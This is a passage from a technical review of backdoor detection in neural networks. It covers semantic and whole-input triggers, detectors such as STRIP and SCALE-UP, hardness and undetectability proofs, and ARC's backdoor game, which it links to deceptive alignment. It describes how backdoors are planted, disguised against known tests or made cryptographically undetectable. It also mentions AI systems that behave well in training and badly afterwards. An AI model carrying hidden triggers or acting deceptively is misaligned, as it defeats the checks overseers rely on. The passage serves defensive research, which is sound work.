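DFTND looks for similarities between changes that mislead the network on one picture and changes that mislead it on all pictures. It classified every CIFAR-10 network as clean, and its highest score was 14, below its threshold of 100. Ex-Ray checks whether pictures with a reconstructed trigger have features like those of genuine members of the target category. SODA looks for a category that behaves differently from the others, and it reached 0.64 on more strongly hardened CIFAR-10 networks. SCALE-UP was designed to check inputs as they arrive, so the researchers had to adapt it to check whole models.

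The comparison favours the new method because it uses reference models, while K-Arm and Ex-Ray do not. The researchers also chose their distance measure after trying 100 combinations of pictures and formulas, partly on the same networks used in the tests, which probably raised their scores. With only 28 networks per test, even a perfect result is compatible with a true J of about 0.80. But the chosen formula also worked on three other network designs, with scores of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.86 on ordinary test pictures.

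Backdoors were harder to detect in face-recognition networks. The researchers trained networks to recognise 100 people and used photographs of someone else as the trigger, so that the network would give this person one of the 100 names. The backdoor worked on 96% of new photographs. Comparing networks on the training pictures gave a J of 0.71, or 24 correct decisions out of 28, while comparing them on test pictures gave a J of 0.50. This is the study's closest test of a backdoor triggered by every photograph of one person, and the method still did much better than chance.

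### When other unfamiliar pictures set off the backdoor

Berta and colleagues also gave the networks unfamiliar pictures that were not triggers. Many poisoned networks tended to put these pictures in the poisoned category too. For example, a network trained to call fruit "horse" might also call a chair or a bridge "horse".

A likely reason is an ambiguity like the one Clarke and colleagues found with handwritten digits. The training data fits both the rule "fruit is a horse" and the rule "anything unfamiliar is a horse", because it contains no correctly labelled pictures of other unfamiliar things.

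This spread makes it easier for a tester to find the backdoor by chance. If a share $p$ of the tester's pictures set it off, the chance that $n$ random pictures all miss it is

$$(1 - p)^n.$$

If one picture in a million triggers the backdoor, a test with 100,000 pictures will miss it 90% of the time. If one in 10,000 does, the chance of missing it is about 1 in 22,000. The tester would also have to recognise that the wrong answers may indicate a backdoor. Clean networks also sort unfamiliar pictures unevenly among categories, so an uneven count does not prove that a network has a backdoor. Clean reference models show how much unevenness is normal.

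For one of their picture sets, the researchers used a program that generates pictures for each category. The network confidently places these pictures in the category even though their features differ from those of its usual members. For the network with the fruit backdoor, the program produced fruit-like pictures for the "horse" category without having seen any of the trigger pictures. The researchers did not build a detector that simply counts unfamiliar pictures.

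Backdoors in all ten categories at once were even easier to detect with the reference comparison, which scored 1.00 on CIFAR-10 with every set of pictures except random noise. SODA scored only 0.14 on the ordinary networks because it looks for one category that stands out.

A backdoor triggered by a single photograph would probably be much harder for the tester to detect, because it affects only a small region of feature space. The study did not test such triggers.

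### What the test requires

Mystery shopping tests a company rather than the model that people use. If the company suspects a test, it can deliver a clean model and put backdoors in others. The authority also needs the full dataset, the recipe and its own reference models, so the method doesn't work for a model trained on the company's private data. Berta and colleagues estimate that a test costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, although the authority can reuse the reference models while the task stays secret. A company that saves money by training for too few epochs could also fail the test without having planted a backdoor.

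The researchers then considered a provider who knows the test and trains the backdoored model to resemble a clean one. They tried to tell 25 clean Imagenette networks from 25 poisoned ones, 15 of which were trained this way. With the generated pictures and 180 reference models, J was 0.72, or 43 correct decisions out of 50, while K-Arm scored 0. With only 28 reference models, J was 0.68. Using ordinary test pictures instead lowered these two values to 0.48 and 0.39 respectively.

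The generated pictures were therefore the best choice against a provider who knew the test. But on the face recognisers, where the backdoors were not disguised, these pictures gave a J of only 0.07. The study did not test disguised backdoors in face recognisers, and these results give little reason to expect the method would find them.

### What the TrojAI programme covered

The TrojAI programme focused on finished models because many organisations get their models from others and can't inspect the training data. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detection. One is trigger inversion, which they call arguably the most successful in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger. The other is weight analysis, which checks the weights for statistical irregularities without running the model. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference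 models are available, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

These competitions are weak evidence about whole-input triggers. According to Berta and colleagues, most of the poisoned models on the TrojAI leaderboard had patch triggers and none had semantic ones. K-Arm was tested on more than 4,000 models and led the leaderboard when Shen and colleagues submitted their paper, but it did no better than guessing on most of the semantic backdoors.

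Reese and colleagues describe triggers based on meaning as an unsolved problem. They warn that an abstract concept or the context of a conversation can trigger a backdoor in a large language model, which makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They also found that a detector for one type of model often fails on another type. A method that finds semantic triggers in image classifiers may therefore need much more work before it can be used on language models.

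Triggers that are fixed phrases are much easier to find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a method that identified a token from the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two small language models, without running the models. Like Microsoft's scanner, this method depends on the trigger having specific words, which a trigger defined by its meaning may not have.

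### How hard detection can be in the worst case

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, who planted the backdoor for Southwest aircraft, also prove that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard. In their version of the task, the defender knows the correct answer $g(x)$ for every input and has to decide whether the network's answer $f(x)$ ever differs from it. A method that did this quickly for every network could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which no fast general method is known.

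The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of $m$ conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether any set of answers meets them all. Each input to the network represents one variable, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Part of the network calculates $f_i(x)$, which is 1 if condition $i$ holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network's output is

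$$f(x) = \max\Big(0, \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x) - m + 1\Big).$$

The output is 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Let the correct answer $g(x)$ always be 0, so that the network makes a mistake only if the puzzle has a solution. For inputs between 0 and 1, the proof adds a step that rounds them to 0 or 1 without lowering the output.

A solution to the puzzle acts like a whole-input trigger because it can be the only one of the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ yes-or-no answers that changes the network's output. Finding it can be extremely hard, even for someone who can read every weight.

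Their second result is about backdoors in very rare inputs. It compares two simple networks whose inputs are $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1. One always outputs 0, and the other outputs

$$\max(0, \; \bar{x} - \tfrac{1}{2}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the numbers. The paper states that the region where $\bar{x}$ is at least ½ has a probability of at most $e^{-n/2}$. This is wrong, both in the main text and in the appendix. The average is as likely to be above ½ as below it, so the probability is one half for any $n$.

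A higher threshold repairs the argument. The inequality that the proof uses, named after Wassily Hoeffding, gives

$$P(\bar{x} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} + t) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

At the printed threshold, $t$ is 0 and the limit is 1, which is trivial. With a threshold of ¾, $t$ is ¼ and the limit is $e^{-n/8}$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so the limit would be $e^{-384}$, or about $10^{-167}$. Outside this tiny region, both networks output 0 and small changes to the input make no difference. A search that starts from a random input and tries to follow the slope of the output therefore finds a slope of zero.

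### What the hardness results mean for real models

The NP-hardness result rules out a fast method that gives the right answer for every network, unless every problem in NP also has a fast method. It doesn't show that typical backdoored networks are hard to check. The proof uses networks built to encode a puzzle, while real backdoors usually come from training, which can leave other traces. The proof also requires the defender to be certain and to count every wrong answer from the network as a backdoor, including unintended mistakes. A defender who accepts some errors has an easier task, as the mystery shopping results show.

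The second result, once repaired, applies only to searches that use outputs and slopes alone. Anyone who read the example network's weights would see its rule immediately, because the network has a single unit. Trained networks are also rarely flat everywhere outside the trigger region. In the mystery shopping study, unfamiliar pictures that were not triggers often got the target label too.

A detector's success on known backdoors doesn't prove that a new model is clean, because the model could contain a backdoor that leaves no trace the detector measures.

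### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can create undetectable backdoors in some settings. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, as does most modern cryptography. The trainer keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can change any input slightly to get a chosen answer.

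The first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The second construction is harder to detect but works only on certain simple types of model. Even a tester with all the weights and training data has no efficient way to distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one.

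The triggers here are slight changes that depend on a secret key, so the proofs don't show that a backdoor triggered by every photograph of a man could be hidden equally well. Undetectability also requires that triggers almost never occur in ordinary data, which would be hard to guarantee if the trigger were a natural kind of input. Both constructions require control over training or the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not produce undetectable backdoors, because it leaves traces that spectral signatures can find.

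One proposed defense is to check the training process instead of the finished model. The company training the model could provide a mathematical proof that it had run an agreed training algorithm correctly, with random numbers that it couldn't manipulate. This would take much more computation than ordinary training, and it wouldn't help customers who also rely on the company to choose the algorithm.

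### Learning the trigger from examples

A defender who has examples of the trigger is in a much better position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. If a model can learn from those examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can learn this too, by running the same training.

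Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the trigger was a writing style, the backdoored models distinguished trigger texts from other texts with 79% accuracy on average, and the defender's models with 80%. When it was a sentence structure, the figures were 86% and 84%. In another test, a secret formula combining 16 numbers determined whether a list was a trigger. The backdoored models memorised many of the lists used in training and classified 82% to 87% of them correctly, but they did not learn the rule. On new lists, both they and the defender's models were right about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

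A backdoor triggered by one photograph is also a memorised example, and there may be no wider rule for the defender to learn. The theorem is more encouraging for a backdoor triggered by every picture of a particular man, because a defender who knew whose face was the trigger could collect other photographs of him. But the theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't provide them.

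## Can a trigger be recognised when it arrives as an input?

Checking inputs as they arrive is easier for a defender than judging the model alone. Finding the one input that triggers a backdoor can take impossibly long, as in the network that encodes a logic puzzle. Once somebody submits that input, the defender no longer has to search for it and only has to decide whether the model would give the same answer without a backdoor.

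Defending against triggers as inputs arrive can help even when no efficient test of the model would reveal the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist and showed how to neutralise them by averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input. Their method assumes that a clean model's answers vary smoothly with the input. Their triggers are slight, precise changes to an input, which random changes can disrupt. A photograph that acts as a trigger would probably still work, because its noisy copies also set off the backdoor.

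### Blending the input with other pictures

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, change the input drastically by blending it with other images, and treat an unusually stable answer as a sign of a trigger. When they blend a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, the network's answer varies. If the 8 also has a small square in the corner that triggers the label 7, the network answers 7 every time.

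For each input, the method makes $N$ blends with randomly chosen clean pictures, usually 100, and calculates

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network gives to label $i$ for blend $n$. This is the average entropy of the answers, and a low value suggests a trigger. The formula measures how sure the network is about each blend. It doesn't directly check that all the blends get the same label, although that is how Gao and colleagues explain the method.

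The defender can set the threshold using clean pictures alone, for example so that only 1% of them fall below it. With this setting, the method caught every trigger picture in four of five tests on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. In the fifth, it missed 1.85% of digits with the small square. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and checking a picture with them took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 5 for ordinary classification.

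### Brightening the input

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes five brighter copies of a picture by multiplying its colour values by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping them at the maximum. On a scale from 0 to 255, a value of 30 becomes 90, 150, 210, 255 and 255. The picture's score is the share of copies that keep its original label. Clean pictures tend to lose their label when brightened, while pictures with a trigger tend to keep the target label. The method needs only the model's labels, not its probabilities.

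The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10. Each score is the chance that the method ranks a random trigger picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Patch whose position and appearance vary | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| Slight warping of the whole picture | 0.475 | 0.918 |
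| Hidden pattern, different for each picture | 0.498 | 0.945 |
| Patch that works only on one category | 0.617 | 0.971 |

STRIP does badly on the last three because it relies on a trigger that works on almost any picture and survives blending. SCALE-UP assumes less, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the network must have overfitted to its poisoned examples. They poisoned 5% to 10% of the training data for most tests. In their theoretical explanation, they treat the network as a simpler kind of model and assume nearly as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

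### Would a whole input survive these changes?

There is little direct evidence on how SCALE-UP or STRIP handles whole-input triggers. Berta and colleagues used SCALE-UP on semantic backdoors only to judge complete models, without running it on the trigger images. They left out STRIP because the two methods are similar. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that simple input filters often fail on semantic triggers, which follow the patterns of natural data.

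Related tests suggest that blending would often fail. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports that STRIP missed most pictures that exploited weaknesses nobody had planted. These weaknesses are features that the model normally uses, and blending mixes them with the features of other pictures. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) states that STRIP fails when the trigger overlaps the main content of the picture, because blending changes the trigger too.

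A trigger that covers the whole picture can still be detected. Gao and colleagues also tested a faint Hello Kitty cartoon of that size, and their method separated all the trigger pictures from the clean ones. The margin was narrow. The highest entropy for a trigger picture was 0.0024, and the lowest for a clean one was 0.0035. The network had probably learned to respond to the cartoon in any picture, whereas training on copies of a single photograph would not teach it to recognise that photograph when blended with another picture.

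If the trigger is any photograph of one man, the network may treat photographs of him much like part of an ordinary category. Blending or brightening one of them would then affect its label about as much as it would for a photograph of anyone else, so neither method would detect anything unusual.

Other triggers are unusually fragile. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests speech models by heavily mixing recordings, which should change an ordinary recording's label, and by mildly distorting them, which should not. An input is suspicious if its label survives the mixing or changes under the distortion. The method learns what is normal from clean recordings and needs only labels from the model. Its average score across seven attacks was 0.979.

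STRIP scored about 0.76 on triggers that changed the emotion in a voice, and SCALE-UP did no better than chance. An attacker can apply such a change to any recording, so these are not whole-input triggers. Altering an input and checking whether its label changes may still be useful for single photographs, since mirroring the chosen image made targeted poisoning much less reliable in Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests. If mirroring changes a photograph's label but most photographs keep theirs, that photograph is worth a closer look. A backdoor that covers a whole identity would probably also pass this test.

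### A game with one random trigger

These methods all depend on guesses about how triggers behave. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ask instead how well any check on an input could work. They describe the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, who both know the class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ that the model could come from, such as all the functions a certain type of network can compute. Each function outputs 0 or 1.

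1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a source of ordinary inputs $D$ and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$, a single input from $D$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and picks a changed function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, and may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs:

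$$f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*), \qquad P_{x \sim D}\big(f^*(x) \ne f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives. It is either the original function with a new random input, or the changed function with the trigger.
5. The defender says which it is.

The defender can read the complete function, draw more inputs from $D$ and see the function's outputs on them, but never sees the other function. Guessing wins half the time. The defender's "confidence" is the probability of winning against the best possible attacker.

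A function $f$ might classify whether a photograph taken at an office door shows the director. A photograph of some visitor is chosen at random, and the attacker changes $f$ to a function $f^*$ that outputs "yes" for that photograph. The photograph is a whole-input trigger because nothing is added to it. The trigger family is the set of inputs on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, and $\varepsilon$ limits the fraction of ordinary inputs that belong to it.

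### Why the attacker may not pick the trigger

An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for two functions that agree on almost every input, treat one as the original, and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. The defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

Even a random trigger doesn't help the defender if the attacker sees it before choosing the original function. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class in which every function answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on the rest. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random. The attacker then picks an original function that answers 1 on $x^*$ and a changed function that answers 1 on some other random input. The two functions differ on only two inputs, so the change is allowed for any $\varepsilon$ that permits two differences.

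The attacker has moved an existing exception away from the trigger. With or without the backdoor, the defender sees a function with one exception at a random place and an input that is almost certainly somewhere else. No method can therefore do better than guessing whether the input is a trigger, even with unlimited computing power.

The correct order prevents this. The attacker has to fix the original exception before the trigger is chosen at random, so the trigger will almost certainly miss it and the original function will return 0 there. The attacker can change that output only by moving the exception to the trigger. The defender then receives the one input on which the function returns 1, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

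### VC dimension and the best possible confidence

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For three inputs, that means all eight combinations of 0 and 1. The class of single exceptions has a VC dimension of 1, because its functions can give any one input either label but none of them labels two inputs 1.

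For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the chance of losing grows in proportion to $\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor. The proof bounds this factor by showing that the best confidence lies between $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ and $1 - \frac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. The best confidence is also never below one half.

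Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor may affect one ordinary input in a million. Then $d\varepsilon$ is 0.001, and the best confidence is between 98.5% and 99.95%. The exact value is unknown and may differ between classes.

The upper limit comes from a set of $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker makes $d - 1$ of them rare, each with probability $\varepsilon$, and gives them random labels. If one becomes the trigger, the attacker reverses its label and changes nothing else. The new labels are as random as the old ones, so the defender can only guess. In the example, 999 such inputs make up about 0.1% of the data, and guessing wrong on half of them lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

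### Predicting the original answer

The defence that gives the lower limit predicts what the original function would have answered. The defender draws a sample of ordinary inputs and labels them with the suspect function. A learning method then uses only this sample to predict the answer on the suspect input. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the result differs from the function's own answer.

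This works because a sample will usually contain none of the few inputs that the backdoor affects, so the prediction reflects the original function. The sample has to be large enough to predict well but small enough to usually avoid those inputs. Christiano and colleagues use about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, or 200,000 in the example. The chance that a sample contains an affected input is then at most one in five. With enough rounds, such samples will almost certainly spoil less than a quarter of the votes.

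The other source of error is the prediction itself. A method from 1994 has an error rate of at most $d/m$ when it learns from $m - 1$ examples, which is about 0.5% here. Voting can't remove this error completely, because some inputs may be hard to predict from any sample. The proof allows for false alarms on up to 1% of inputs to a clean model and for missing up to 2% of triggers, an average of 1.5%. In daily use, there could be up to 10,000 false alarms per million inputs, and they would tend to fall on unusual inputs that the model had correctly learned as exceptions.

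Christiano and colleagues adapted the vote from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022), which built on the kind of voting that Levine and Feizi used. Those earlier methods train on the possibly poisoned dataset and assume that an attacker can change only a limited number of its examples. In the game, the attacker can change the model in any way, and the defender needs only ordinary inputs, which the suspect model labels.

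### What a wider trigger family does to the guarantee

A backdoor that also responds to similar inputs affects a larger share of the data, so $\varepsilon$ is larger. The table shows the limits for a VC dimension of 1,000.

| Largest share of ordinary inputs affected | Confidence that the vote guarantees (%) | Limit for any defence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5 | 99.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85 | 99.5 |
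| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 95 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 | 75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

Green cars make up roughly one in 2,000 images in CIFAR-10. If a backdoor affects one in 1,000 inputs, no method is guaranteed to recognise the trigger noticeably better than guessing. A sample small enough to miss the backdoor would have only a few hundred inputs, too few to learn a function from such a flexible class.

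However, a wide trigger family is easier to find by testing the model on random inputs beforehand, though the tester must know the correct answers, which the defender in the game does not. Such testing therefore complements the vote to some extent, since the vote works best on narrow families.

The share also depends on which inputs count as ordinary. Suppose the backdoor responds to every photograph of a certain man. The vote's guarantee of 98.5% still holds if he appears in one in a million photographs taken at the office door, but not if he works in the building and appears in one in 1,000.

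The game picks its trigger at random from ordinary data, so it doesn't cover triggers that never occur there, such as Southwest aircraft for a model trained and tested on CIFAR-10. The predictions are accurate on average over $D$, but the theorem doesn't limit how wrong they can be outside $D$.

### Defenders with limited time

The learning method from 1994 can take exponential time, so the vote is impractical as it stands. Christiano and colleagues also study "efficient" defences, which run in time polynomial in the size of the input and the reciprocal of the permitted chance of losing. They let the defender assume that $\varepsilon$ is small enough, since even a defender with unlimited computing time would lose if it were large.

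If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, an efficient defence is to use that algorithm to make the predictions. About 920 votes are enough for 99% confidence.

Some classes of functions are easy to defend but hard to learn, so the reverse does not hold. One example is a class of random-looking functions, each with a single input whose output is set separately. Nobody can efficiently learn such a function from examples. But its description includes the special input, so the defender only has to check whether the suspect input matches it. This example relies on an idealised source of randomness, and Christiano and colleagues regard it as contrived.

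General circuits are networks of logic gates and are about as expressive as neural networks. No efficient defence exists for them if two cryptographic assumptions hold: some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave the same. In the proof, the original circuit uses a hidden key to produce answers that look random. The changed circuit differs only on the trigger, and the scrambling hides the change, so an efficient defender can identify the trigger only negligibly better than by guessing.

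The trigger family in this proof is as small as possible, which is the best case for the unlimited defender. The information needed to recognise the trigger is therefore available, but extracting it would take too long. A defender who had the hidden key could recognise the trigger easily.

### Small decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a "leaf", which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree has a limited number of leaves, the defender can recognise a trigger by counting the tests. Very few inputs reach a leaf that takes many tests, so an input that does is being handled as a special case.

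To see why this works, let $a$ be the number of different questions that the original tree asks about the trigger, and $b$ the number that the changed tree asks. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. These inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of the total, so

$$2^{-(a+b)} \le \varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, $a$ and $b$ can't both be small. A random trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original tree, because there are few leaves and each deep one covers few inputs, so it must reach a deep leaf in the changed tree.

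For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a confidence of 99%, the defender raises the alarm if the input passes through 17 or more questions on its way to a leaf. The 99% guarantee holds only if the backdoor affects less than one input in ten billion. The check takes about as long as using the tree once and needs no other inputs.

Christiano and colleagues call this a "mechanistic" defence because it examines how the model reaches its answer. They hope to find similar defences for other kinds of model. However, looking for rare events inside the model is not always enough. Thomas Read found a logical formula that gives a wrong answer on exactly one input, although each of its steps handles only combinations that are common on ordinary inputs. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that is almost never active, so a defence might have to simplify a model before inspecting it.

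### From the game to trained networks

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of weights. The small CIFAR-10 network that Gao and colleagues tested has 308,394 weights. With a VC dimension that large, the vote guarantees better than even odds only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one ordinary input in nine million. Each round of the vote would then need nearly two million pictures, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000. However, ARC notes that this kind of theory greatly overstates how many examples networks need in practice, so the vote could work much better than its guarantee.

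Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that needs less computation and changes the model instead of the input. The defender picks a random function close to the suspect one and checks whether the two agree on the suspect input. If a backdoor affects few inputs, the functions near the backdoored model are almost the same as those near the original, so most of them should give the original model's answer. The guarantee is only slightly weaker than for the vote. For a real network, a defender might approximate this by making random changes to the weights, without training new models. Christiano and colleagues report no experiments with either method.

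The game differs most from a real attack in that it picks the trigger at random. An attacker who wants to enter the office will use his own face, and one who is free to choose will prefer an unusual picture, because targeted poisoning works best on those. The correct labels of unusual pictures are also the hardest to predict from other examples. A guarantee of 98.5% is an average over random triggers, so a defence could meet it and still fail every time on a small set of unusual pictures, and an attacker could choose a trigger from that set.

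ARC studies the game because of "deceptive alignment", the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training and badly when there are signs that training is over. ARC raises a related problem with applying the game to this case. Nobody picks a trigger at random, and ordinary training produces the hidden behaviour, so training new models on the suspect model's answers might produce it again. ARC therefore proposes other versions of the game, such as one in which the defender can also see the attacker's computations, as a developer can observe training.

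*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses the suspect model's answers to produce new ones that are accurate on average, without trying to detect triggers. This can be done efficiently when the correct function is close to linear or to a polynomial. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) extends the earlier study of targeted poisoning to data that no function in the class fits perfectly. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs backdoors that no algorithm can find from the model alone, however much computing power it has, which makes checks on individual inputs more important.

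Kaneko links the difficulty of reconstructing a trigger to the VC dimension of the function that decides whether an input is a trigger. That function can be far simpler than the whole network. For example, recognising one man's face requires a much simpler function than recognising everyone's. A defender with examples of the trigger may therefore need far fewer of them than the size of the network would suggest.
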